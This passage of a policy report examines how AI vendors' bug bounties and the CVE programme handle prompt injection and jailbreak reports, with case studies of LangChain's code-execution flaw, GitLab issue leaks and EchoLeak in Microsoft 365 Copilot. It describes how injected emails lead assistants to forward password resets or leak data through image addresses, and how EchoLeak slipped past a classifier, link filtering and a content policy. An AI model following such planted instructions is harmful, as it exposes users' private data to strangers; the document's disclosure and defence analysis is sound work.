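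OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through separate programmes with much stricter rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the programme's questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Researchers had to apply to take part. The fixed list of questions gave everyone the same measure of success, and paying whoever succeeded first avoided arguments over duplicate reports.

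*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar programme at Anthropic. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that draw detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The programme is meant to test Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to block such exchanges. Participants need relevant experience and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Earlier rounds offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025.

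The email attack does not qualify for that programme, because forwarding someone's password resets does not involve the model answering a dangerous question. A report about stolen mail would belong in Anthropic's ordinary security bounty. Because jailbreaks and injections fall under separate bounties, OpenAI could pay an approved researcher more for a jailbreak that harmed nobody during the test than its safety bounty later offered for an injection that leaked a user's data.

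### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's 2023 exclusion left it unclear whether the email attack was a content problem or a security problem. Under the rules of its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, OpenAI explicitly accepts reports of third-party prompt injection when an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are still out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns.

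OpenAI still did not call such an injection a security vulnerability. It set up the programme for safety and abuse risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", and its staff may move a report between this programme and the older security bounty. A researcher can therefore be paid for the email attack without OpenAI deciding whether it is a security vulnerability. Google's old abuse bounty had also allowed this.

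The programme covers agents that act or read data on users' behalf, including the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top award is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommendations for dealing with it. A report on the email assistant could recommend requiring the user to approve every outgoing message. That would give OpenAI a specific change to make even if the model still followed strangers' instructions, addressing the difficulty it had raised about model problems in 2023.

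An injection must also work at least 50% of the time. Reliability is seldom a question with ordinary software flaws, because the same input usually gives the same result. A language model may follow an injected instruction once and ignore it on the next attempt. According to Brown and Jaycox, when an attack fails for Google's reviewers, they can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in every hundred tries.

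A company would want a threshold because an injection that rarely works takes many attempts to confirm. Suppose each attempt is independent. If an injection works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the reviewer needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance.

OpenAI's threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous an injection is. An injection that works 10% of the time falls far below the threshold, yet an attacker who emails it to a thousand people with vulnerable assistants can expect about a hundred victims. Ten attempts against the same person have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

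*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the 50% rule "far too high of a burden" for this sort of reason. The essay also quotes the programme's detailed rules, which are more flexible. They say OpenAI will consider "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", though the researcher then has to prove that the result was not a fluke. OpenAI could therefore accept the 10% injection, but acceptance isn't guaranteed.

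The rule also makes the wording of an attack matter more than it does for most flaws. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, most of the OpenAI models rarely followed a plain hidden command, but followed it more than half the time when it came with forged reasoning. If a product behaved like those models, a report using the plain command would miss the threshold. A report that added the forged reasoning could pass, although both would describe an agent that could read a stranger's text and upload secrets.

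OpenAI has since raised its rewards. Exceptional critical findings became eligible for up to $172,000 in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). This is more than twenty times the safety bounty's opening maximum, so a researcher's reward could depend heavily on whether OpenAI handles an injection as a security flaw or as a safety issue.

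### The email assistant under each set of rules

The table compares three reports about the email assistant, assuming each company sold it. In the first, the attacker's email makes the assistant forward password-reset messages. In the second, the email only makes the assistant's summary misleading. In the third, the user jailbreaks the assistant.

| Rules | Forwards password resets | Gives a misleading summary | User's own jailbreak |
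|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Accepted as Critical or Important | Content issue | Out of scope |
| Google, 2023 | Accepted | Accepted only if it affects a decision about the victim | Out of scope |
| Google, 2025 | Accepted, close to a listed example | Probably a content issue | Out of scope |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Belongs in the security bounty | Not covered | Only for jailbreaks that pass its biology test |
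| OpenAI, 2026 | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Only with plausible and material harm | Out of scope, except in private campaigns |

Microsoft's rating of the stolen password resets depends on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction, which its table leaves open. The attack runs only if the user makes that request. If Microsoft regards the request as normal use of the product, the flaw needs no user interaction and is Critical. Otherwise, it is only Important. The amounts in Microsoft's Copilot bounty may not apply in either case, because the company sends reports about related online services to its separate Microsoft 365 bounty.

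A misleading summary is harder to classify. David C's job applicant, whose CV tricks the recruiter's software into approving it, has not stolen anything or accessed anyone's account. Google's 2023 criteria would arguably cover the attack, because a decision that affects the recruiter depends on the software's answer. Under Microsoft's 2024 table, the attacker has only influenced the output, unless the approval counts as a privileged action on the recruiter's behalf. The recruiter may still interview or hire the wrong person. The rules cover harms that security staff already know from other software, such as stolen data and actions without permission, better than they cover harms to a person or program that relies on a bad answer.

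### How many reports, and how much money

In the first year after Google published its criteria, it received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products and paid over $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which Brown and Jaycox said was similar to the rate across Google's bounty programmes. The rate would probably have been lower if most AI reports had been complaints about silly answers. It covers every kind of AI flaw, so the rate for injection alone could be higher or lower.

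By October 2025 the total had risen to more than $430,000. Most of the increase probably came from an April 2025 event in Tokyo, where Google invited researchers to attack its AI products. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards from the event, or around $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year. The invited researchers had more experience than the average person who submits a report, and Google had chosen the targets, so the jump is weak evidence of how an ordinary researcher with an injection report would fare.

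News outlets disagree about how much Google's new AI programme paid in 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the programme and $890,000 for all AI reports, whereas SecurityWeek attributes the full $890,000 to the programme. TechRadar's breakdown seems more likely, since the programme only opened in October, six months after the Tokyo event. Neither article gives a separate figure for injection.

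OpenAI's numbers are much smaller. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that its security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and the launch of the safety bounty. Quinn, a reporter for the news site DIGIT, found that the safety bounty had rewarded two reports in its first few days, at an average of $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives a later count of six and a recent average of $250, the lowest amount the programme pays.

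The essay says the most likely reason for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. It also suggests that few researchers may have known about the programme, or that OpenAI may have been interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Six rewards are too few to choose between these explanations, and OpenAI publishes no list of accepted and rejected reports. It is also unclear how many of the six were for injections, since the programme covers other misbehaviour by agents and leaks of OpenAI's own information.

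In October 2023, the bounty platform HackerOne and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, named prompt injection the most common vulnerability in generative AI, TechRepublic reported. That ranking doesn't show how many prompt injection reports vendors received or accepted.

Invalid reports are a growing burden on bug bounties. In October 2026, Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty after what Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, describes as a surge of invalid submissions written with AI. The freeze did not cover Google's AI bounty, but it helps explain why programmes want proof that is quick to check. Reviewers need longer to confirm or dismiss a report of an injection that works only occasionally.

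### Policies at 264 vendors

Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have written far more about AI reports than most companies that sell AI. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) took 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched the vendors' websites, bounty platforms and other public sources for disclosure policies. The vendors included makers of large models, companies with AI applications, and suppliers of tools for building AI.

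Of the vendors, 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the rest offered only a contact address or something similar. A researcher who finds an injection flaw at a company with no channel may never get to discuss whether it is in scope.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check that the categories were reliable, two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

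Fourteen policies mentioned prompt injection, and ten of them put it in scope. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks, and three accepted them. When policies described a flaw by the security goal it violated, such as keeping one customer's data from another, 29 of 32 mentions were in scope. So the same attack on the email assistant may be more likely to be accepted if the researcher reports it as unauthorised access to a user's mail rather than as prompt injection. The report would then describe a harm the vendor already promises to prevent, with the injection as the means.

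The ten acceptances are a small number, and they come from the roughly 5% of vendors in the sample whose policies mentioned prompt injection. Those vendors had thought about the issue enough to write about it. The study also covered only published policies, and a vendor can reject a report that its policy seems to accept.

A vendor may also fix a prompt injection flaw when its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as "silent" because they had some means of receiving reports but had not updated their policies for AI. One of them was Cursor, which makes a coding tool and had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI flaws to the categories that researchers can choose when they submit a report, including in programmes whose own rules don't mention them. Researchers in those programmes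 can choose the correct category but still not know whether the vendor will accept the report.

A "restrictive" group of 103 vendors was made up of the 96 that had no reporting channel and seven that refused AI reports outright. Tripadvisor, for example, declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, while the bank Nubank excluded products built on language models but described the exclusion as temporary.

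The remaining 46 vendors had made what Piao and colleagues call "proactive clarification". Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, added AI products or flaws to their existing rules with little explanation. The last eight, including OpenAI, directed reports of AI problems to a separate channel, such as a form or an email address, and paid nothing for them.

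Eight vendors said they excluded some AI issues because the issues had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected from a model. Five said the issues were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch them. Vendors gave these reasons for AI issues in general, including hallucinations, so the counts do not show how many would apply them to an email that uses prompt injection to steal data. A vendor that cites a lack of impact can change its mind when a researcher demonstrates the theft. If the vendor considers the behaviour normal for a language model, a demonstration may not help, because the vendor can accept the report as accurate and still see nothing to fix.

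Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public information on rewards for AI flaws, and 20 of them used the same scale as for ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. Even the nine that paid more did not exceed their top award for a conventional flaw.

The study also found that when a vendor builds on another company's model, a researcher may not know which of the two should receive a report, or even which model the product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either pass such reports on or disclose whose AI they depend on. About half of the companies that make models mentioned AI in their disclosure policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. In the email assistant's case, the model's maker may therefore be better prepared to receive the report, but it cannot close the assistant's outgoing channel.

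Policies changed quickly during the study period. Seven companies updated their rules on AI in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 by August, when the data end. OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty seven months later. The company now pays for reports of third-party injections that it would previously have sent to an unpaid form or judged under the ambiguous wording of 2023, so it no longer belongs with the vendors that offer only a side channel. Its public programme still does not accept jailbreaks.

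## When an injection flaw gets a CVE identifier

A researcher can earn a bounty for reporting an injection flaw without the flaw ever getting a public record. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must follow a separate set of rules when assigning identifiers. The CVE Program's current version of these rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. None of them deals specifically with prompt injection, so CNAs have to work out how the general rules apply.

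The rules use "must" for a CNA's obligations and "should" for recommendations. Most of the guidance on what counts as a vulnerability is a recommendation, so a vendor that doubts an injection report has a good deal of freedom in deciding whether it describes one.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The email assistant's flaw easily meets the first part of the programme's definition, an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, once the password resets have left the mailbox. The second part covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The vendor may never have written down that strangers can't give the assistant orders, but users would take that for granted. Showing that an attacker broke such a policy doesn't require finding a faulty line of code. According to the CVE Program (2024), Erick Galinkin spoke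 at a workshop for CNAs in October 2024 about the potential for assigning identifiers when a language model violates such a policy.

Rule 4.1.2 recommends against treating a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. Its examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and any other violation of security policy. The results are much the same as under Microsoft's and Google's bounty rules. An injection that forwards password resets has a security impact because it gives the attacker access, but one that only makes a summary rude does not. The job applicant whose CV fools the recruiter's software is again a hard case because he gains no access, so a CNA would have to identify a security policy that he violated.

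A reluctant vendor is most likely to cite rule 4.1.6, which concerns "inherently imperfect" ways of detecting attacks or making them harder. Bypassing such a defence normally isn't a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor made a specific mistake in implementing it. Suppose the email vendor adds a filter that catches most injected messages, and a researcher finds wording that gets through. That alone would not normally get an identifier. A flaw that made the filter skip every message above a certain length could get one, because it would be a specific implementation mistake.

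The case for a CVE identifier is stronger if the message that gets past detection also makes the assistant forward password resets. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller reports that the CVE Program's AI working group drew this distinction early on. Injections that essentially bypass detection would generally not qualify, but those that expose personal data or cause another classic security problem could. Keller's account is second-hand, but it agrees with the rules.

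A vendor could still describe the entire attack as a bypass of the model's training, which is another imperfect defence. The researcher could answer that training is fundamentally ineffective at protecting a whole mailbox, especially if models are "inherently confusable", as David C put it. The programme reworded rule 4.1.6 in August 2026 to clarify it, but the new text does not settle this argument.

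Other reasons for refusing an identifier are weaker. Rule 4.2.3 says a CNA must not decide based on the type of technology alone, and its examples include cloud services and AI. Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning an identifier whether or not a fix is available. OpenAI excluded model problems from its 2023 bounty mainly because they were hard to fix, so that would not be a good reason to withhold an identifier. Rule 4.1.13 lets CNAs recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change, as happened with protocols that send data unencrypted. A behaviour that a vendor called a feature in 2023 could therefore count as a vulnerability later.

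Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier so that people can at least identify and discuss the problem.

Under these rules, a CNA must not assign an identifier to a vulnerability it doesn't intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or the CNA expects it to become public. The rules recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. The email assistant's vendor could close the leak overnight, but it still seems to have a good reason to publish, because a user whose password resets had gone to an attacker would need to secure those accounts.

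### One identifier or ten

CNAs count two problems as separate vulnerabilities if engineers could fix one without fixing the other. If the email assistant leaks data by sending mail and by loading images, its vendor could close one channel and leave the other open, so a CNA would probably assign two identifiers. Two differently worded emails that use the same channel would share one identifier. When a CNA can't tell whether two problems can be fixed separately, it should assign a single identifier.

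Counting vulnerabilities gets harder when several products depend on the same model. Suppose ten companies each sell an email assistant built on a model from an eleventh company, and the same injected message makes all ten forward password resets. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. The CNA has to determine whether that functionality can be used securely.

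If there is a secure way to use the model, each of the ten companies failed to use the model securely, and the CNA must assign ten identifiers. If three of the companies had stopped the attack by making users approve outgoing mail, the CNA would assign only seven. If there is no secure way to use the model, the CNA must assign one identifier for all ten assistants. A CNA that is uncertain should assign ten.

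The rules don't define "secure". It might mean that the model must never follow a stranger's instructions. David C doubted that language models could meet that standard, and if he is right there would be one identifier, in effect for the model, with no complete fix to record. "Secure" might also mean that the rest of the assistant prevents harm when the model does obey a stranger. A company could block outside images and either remove the assistant's ability to send mail or make the user approve every message. By this standard there is a secure way, and every company that neglected it gets its own identifier.

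The more practical standard better fits the events of 2023, when Microsoft and Anthropic stopped image leaks without relying on their models to recognise injections. It also produces more useful records, because a customer can look up whether a particular company has fixed its assistant. But some products can't adopt the safer design and still do their job. An assistant that answers strangers' mail unsupervised has to read untrusted text, see private messages and send replies, the combination that Meta's Rule of Two is meant to prevent. A CNA might conclude that the model can't be used securely for that purpose, even though it can be used securely to summarise mail.

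Each of the ten companies might instead include a copy of a downloadable model in its product. Under rule 4.2.13, products that are vulnerable because they share vulnerable code must share one identifier. The rules don't specify whether a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, count as code. A CNA that is unsure whether the products share vulnerable code should assign separate identifiers.

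One of the ten companies might also blame the model's maker. If a company and its supplier are both CNAs, and the company learns of a vulnerability in something its product depends on, it must notify the supplier and let the supplier decide first whether to assign a CVE identifier. OpenAI is a CNA, so it would decide first on a flaw that another company traced to an OpenAI model.

### When the vendor refuses

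The vendor's first opportunity to assign an identifier is called the right of first refusal, and it has a time limit. Suppose a researcher has already published the email attack and asks the vendor, which is a CNA, for an identifier. The vendor might refuse within 72 hours, fail to answer in that time, or have already announced that it won't assign identifiers to such flaws. A Root, which oversees a group of CNAs, must then decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. That may be a CNA of last resort, which takes cases that other CNAs don't cover.

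A vendor therefore can't keep a public flaw out of the catalogue just by refusing to assign an identifier. It has more control over a private report. If the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the programme's dispute process. If it agrees that there is one but declines to assign an identifier, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to do so. A researcher whose own organisation is a CNA with suitable scope can assign the identifier directly. The August 2026 revision made clear that no dispute is needed when both sides agree that the vulnerability exists.

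The same revision requires a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without confidentiality terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right of first refusal. This requirement could affect a vendor that takes requests only through a bug bounty with strict secrecy rules, like those Moussouris criticised in OpenAI's 2023 programme.

In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, discussed a case in which a vendor's CNA at first did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. Another CNA opened a dispute on the researcher's behalf with MITRE, the non-profit that serves as the programme's secretariat, and eventually published the record itself. The minutes leave out the names and the nature of the flaw, so it may not have involved AI.

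Board members also said that the 72 hours for assigning an identifier begin only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. This seems to conflict with the rule for public flaws, which counts from when the Root learns of the refusal, and the August revision lists no change to that rule. Under the members' interpretation, there is no fixed deadline for deciding whether an injection flaw is a vulnerability, which is the most contested step in these cases.

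A vendor that disagrees with a published record can dispute it, and the record may then carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed how to handle permanently disputed records. Some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision, while others preferred to show both sides and let users judge. Injection records seem especially likely to stay disputed, because the two sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability.

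The CNAs of last resort also face growing queues of flaws found with AI tools, many of them with incomplete technical information, Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said at a forum in July 2026 (CVE Program, 2026). Reviewers have to divide their attention between these and injection cases that need careful judgement.

### OpenAI's policy and Microsoft's practice

OpenAI (2025) published its CVE assignment policy on 20 November 2025. The company generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to server-side flaws. A flaw must also be exploitable and important, and the policy covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities which include behavior or content", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses.

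The policy doesn't name prompt injection. If OpenAI sold the email assistant as a hosted service, the leak would usually get no CVE identifier because it would be a server-side flaw. If users installed the assistant on their own computers, the leak might qualify, unless OpenAI treated it as a matter of model behaviour. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules also left unclear whether such a leak was a security flaw or a matter of model behaviour. The 2026 Safety Bug Bounty settled that question for payments, but a report that earns a reward doesn't necessarily get an identifier.

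In June 2024 Microsoft began an initiative to publish CVE records for cloud vulnerabilities that need no action from users, and Google later modelled its own initiative on Microsoft's, according to December 2024 minutes of the CVE Board (2024). Board members worried that other CNAs would misunderstand what the new approach required of them. Amazon's record for Kiro Web also covers a cloud vulnerability that needs no action from users. The CVE Program has a tag for records in which every affected product exists only as a hosted service.

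OpenAI's reluctance to assign CVE identifiers to server-side flaws seems to conflict with rule 4.2.3, which gives cloud as an example of a technology type that can't be the sole ground for a decision. OpenAI could answer that its decision depends on whether users need to act, which the rules treat as relevant, and that "generally" leaves room for exceptions. This defence is reasonable when OpenAI repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, but weaker when data may already have leaked or a researcher has published the attack. Rule 4.2.2.1 recommends an identifier for any vulnerability within the CNA's scope that is public or soon will be, even if users have nothing to install.

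That rule also doesn't require the flaw to be important. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial for AI companies that find flaws in other organisations' software, recommends a record for every qualifying public disclosure "regardless of severity level". A company that joined the pilot while following a policy like OpenAI's could assign CVE identifiers to minor flaws in other organisations' products but not to minor flaws in its own. This would be awkward, but it wouldn't breach the pilot's terms, which don't govern how a vendor treats its own products.

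OpenAI has a better case for excluding model behaviour. Jailbreaks and hallucinations often have no security impact, and in those cases rule 4.1.2 would exclude them anyway. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues more broadly that identifiers rarely belong on models. It compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the vulnerability is in the application that failed to sanitize the queries. In NVIDIA's view, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is also working as designed, and the application should have controlled access to the model or detected the attack.

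NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether a CVE identifier would help users find and repair a problem specific to that model. It says the answer to both questions is almost always no. Every model is open to adversarial prompts, so a CVE record for one model's susceptibility would not identify a problem specific to it. The main exception is a model deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because the sabotage is specific to that set of weights.

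NVIDIA also says that CVE identifiers exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses. The rules only partly support that view, since they recommend an identifier even when no fix is available and use fixability mainly to decide how many to assign. NVIDIA's argument also supports only part of OpenAI's policy. NVIDIA would assign identifiers to the application rather than the model, but OpenAI makes both the model and the application in ChatGPT and runs them on its own servers. Under OpenAI's policy, an injection flaw in the application could still go without an identifier because it is server-side.

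Hosted AI products also change often, sometimes more than once a day, which makes it difficult to state which versions are affected. The CVE Board (2024) discussed this in August 2024 and noted that cloud services had a similar problem. In the Kiro Web record, Amazon gave dates, from 18 May to 30 October 2026, instead of version numbers. The rules allow this, so frequent updates don't prevent a flaw from getting a record.

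OpenAI's policy may not determine whether a flaw that is already public gets an identifier. A vendor that documents in advance that it won't assign one has in effect used its right of first refusal, and a Root then has to decide. It's unclear whether OpenAI's "generally not" is definite enough to count. A researcher can avoid that question by asking OpenAI directly and waiting 72 hours.

### The working group's playbook

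The CVE AI Working Group grew out of a few extra meetings in 2024, before the Board had voted to create it. That August, its members discussed whether poor output from an AI product could be a vulnerability, and what to do when a company uses a model trained for medicine in an unrelated business. They considered ordinary flaws in AI tools straightforward. By December the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on what was "CVE-able" in AI. One Board member said guidelines were urgent because outside organisations might otherwise decide the scope of CVE identifiers in AI.

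The survey asked members for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign an identifier. In January 2025 the group reported "surprisingly mixed results" to the CVE Board (2025). The minutes include neither figures nor the cases that divided members, so the survey reveals little about injection in particular. The mixed results do suggest that vendors' policies differ partly because it is hard to decide when to assign an identifier, and not only because vendors want fewer public records.

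The group was already drafting a guidance document, which it later called a playbook, when the CVE Board (2025) met on 8 January, two weeks before the Board heard the survey results. The CVE Program (2025) planned a review of the first draft for 12 May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. On 1 October the group presented the Board with a draft for organisations that release products with AI in them. It covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files.

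The group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications, not the models. By that reasoning, each of the ten email assistants in the example would probably get its own identifier. The Board discussed the need for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

Existing records also suggest that most AI-related flaws are ordinary software flaws. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% were relevant to AI, and two-thirds of those concerned traditional vulnerabilities. That leaves roughly 670 records for all attacks on the AI itself, including injection.

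The programme doesn't appear to have published the playbook in the fourteen months since the Board saw it. The August 2026 rules list several other documents that CNAs may need to consult, such as the dispute policy, but not the playbook. CNAs still have to decide injection cases using the general rules and their own judgement.

### CWE-1427 and indirect injection

A CVE record must state the type or cause of the vulnerability, and CNAs should use the CWE catalogue to do so. The obvious label for an injection flaw seems to be CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. It falls under CWE-77, the broader category for command injection. Contributors had submitted material on prompt injection as early as March 2023, shortly before OpenAI told Rehberger that the image behaviour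 was a feature.

According to the guidance for analysts, CWE-1427 is only for failures to neutralise input while generating the prompt. Indirect injection may therefore belong under a different CWE number, but the guidance doesn't include one.

Two analysts could reasonably disagree about how to classify the email assistant's flaw. One might say the vendor put the attacker's message into the prompt without properly marking or cleaning it, which would make the flaw CWE-1427. The other might say the vendor's mistake was to let a stranger's text influence a model that could read the whole mailbox and send mail. That is a design fault, and marking the message more clearly might not have fixed it.

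The rest of the entry doesn't settle the disagreement. According to its description, developers should treat outside sources with untrusted content as potentially malicious, which suggests that CWE-1427 includes indirect injection after all. An assistant that summarises mail has to read messages from strangers, so the vendor can't solve the problem by leaving those messages out of the prompt.

"Neutralization" is an awkward word too, since the Common Weakness Enumeration's *CWE 1427* acknowledges that a model often can't tell malicious language from the rest of its prompt. The weakness can enter through the application's design, the model's training or the integration of the two, so the CWE 1427 label doesn't show whether the model's maker or the application's vendor is responsible. The entry adds that the harm to integrity and access control depends on what the application does.

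Analysts can also classify the flaw by a later step in the attack. A related entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to validate what an AI model generates, according to Cisco, whose staff help lead the CWE working group on AI. A record may list several causes. Amazon's Kiro Web record lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the entry for injected operating system commands. A CNA could label the email leak as an exposure of private data and omit CWE-1427. The record would be just as valid, but people searching CWE-1427 for injection flaws would miss it.

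## Injection flaws that received CVE identifiers, and what was fixed

### LangChain's calculator

A prompt injection flaw received a CVE identifier as early as 5 April 2023, six days before OpenAI opened its bug bounty, which excluded most model problems. The flaw was in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an attacker could use prompt injection to run arbitrary code through its LLMMathChain component.

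The LangChain component answered maths questions by having the model write out the calculation. Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374* explains that the component then passed the model's output to Python's exec function. That function runs any Python program, not only calculations. An attacker who could influence the question could get the model to write a program that read private files, and LangChain would run it on the developer's machine.

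The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores and labels to CVE records, scored the flaw 9.8. According to the ratings behind that score, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an attacker needed no account and no help from a victim, and could do serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Before CWE-1427 existed, NVD filed the flaw under CWE-74, a broad category for injection of all kinds. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), added CWE-94, for code injection.

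ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists a change to LangChain's code as the patch. LangChain's developers had not trained the models people used with the library, so they could repair only the library.

In May 2026 GitHub published CVE-2026-44717, a record of the same mistake in a small maths service that AI agents can call. The service evaluated expressions with a similar Python function, and the flaw also scored 9.8. The record appears in the CWE listing for prompt injection and has "Prompt Injection" in its title, but its description gives unchecked input as the cause and never mentions a language model.

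### GitLab's private issues

CVE-2024-3303 affected the paid edition of GitLab, a platform where teams store code and track their work in tickets called issues. An attacker could use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue. The attacker needed an account and a victim had to do something first, which suggests that the victim's assistant read text the attacker had planted. A researcher known as joaxcar reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty.

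GitLab reserved the CVE identifier on 4 April 2024 and published the record on 13 February 2025. It filed the flaw under CWE-1427, which had not yet been proposed when GitLab reserved the identifier. Customers who run GitLab on their own servers had to upgrade, so GitLab needed to tell them about the flaw in any case.

GitLab scored the flaw 6.4, but yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) lists NVD's score as 5.7. GitLab considered the attack complex and capable of serious harm to integrity as well as confidentiality, while NVD considered it simple and saw no harm to integrity. The flaw's description mentions only copying, so NVD's judgement on integrity fits it better.

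The record lists the versions customers should install, but GitLab restricts access to its own ticket and to the researcher's report, so outsiders can't see what its engineers changed. A second GitLab record, CVE-2026-96893 from October 2026, is more informative. It describes a flaw that let one user put instructions into an AI agent's prompt and run commands that appeared to come from someone else. According to the CWE listing, GitLab attributed the flaw to the code that assembles the agent's conversation. An employee had found it. This time GitLab published the record 20 days after reserving the identifier. It scored the flaw 7.3, using the same ratings as for the 2024 flaw except that it now rated the attack as simple.

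### EchoLeak

The best-known CVE for a prompt injection flaw is CVE-2025-32711, which covers EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their email, files and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt.

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that caused its software to retrieve the attacker's email. The model then followed the instructions in the email, picked out the most sensitive information in its prompt and leaked it through the address of an image.

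This is the image leak that Rehberger reported to Microsoft in 2023, but Microsoft had since built several defences against it, and the attack had to get past each one:

- A classifier checked incoming content for injections. The email was worded as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- Copilot's software removed outside links and images from answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them.
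- A Content Security Policy stopped the browser from contacting unknown servers. It allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch material from other servers on request, so the stolen data left through Microsoft's own service.
- Copilot normally cited the sources of its answers. The email told it not to mention the email.

The researchers' first version of the attack required the victim to click a link, and a later one required them to accept an invitation to a website run by the attacker. Using the Teams address removed the need for either. The attack could reach anything in the model's prompt, including earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented it.

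Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the complete server-side fix to May, about four months after the report. The fix required no action from customers. Microsoft reserved the CVE identifier on 9 April and published the record on 11 June, the day Aim Labs went public. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected, and CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after publication.

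### What Microsoft changed

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began removing the overlooked kinds of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Both fixes change the software around the model. The second offers stronger protection, because an email that never enters the prompt can't give the model instructions, however it is worded. But excluding external messages also makes Copilot less useful, since employees often ask about mail from outside their company.

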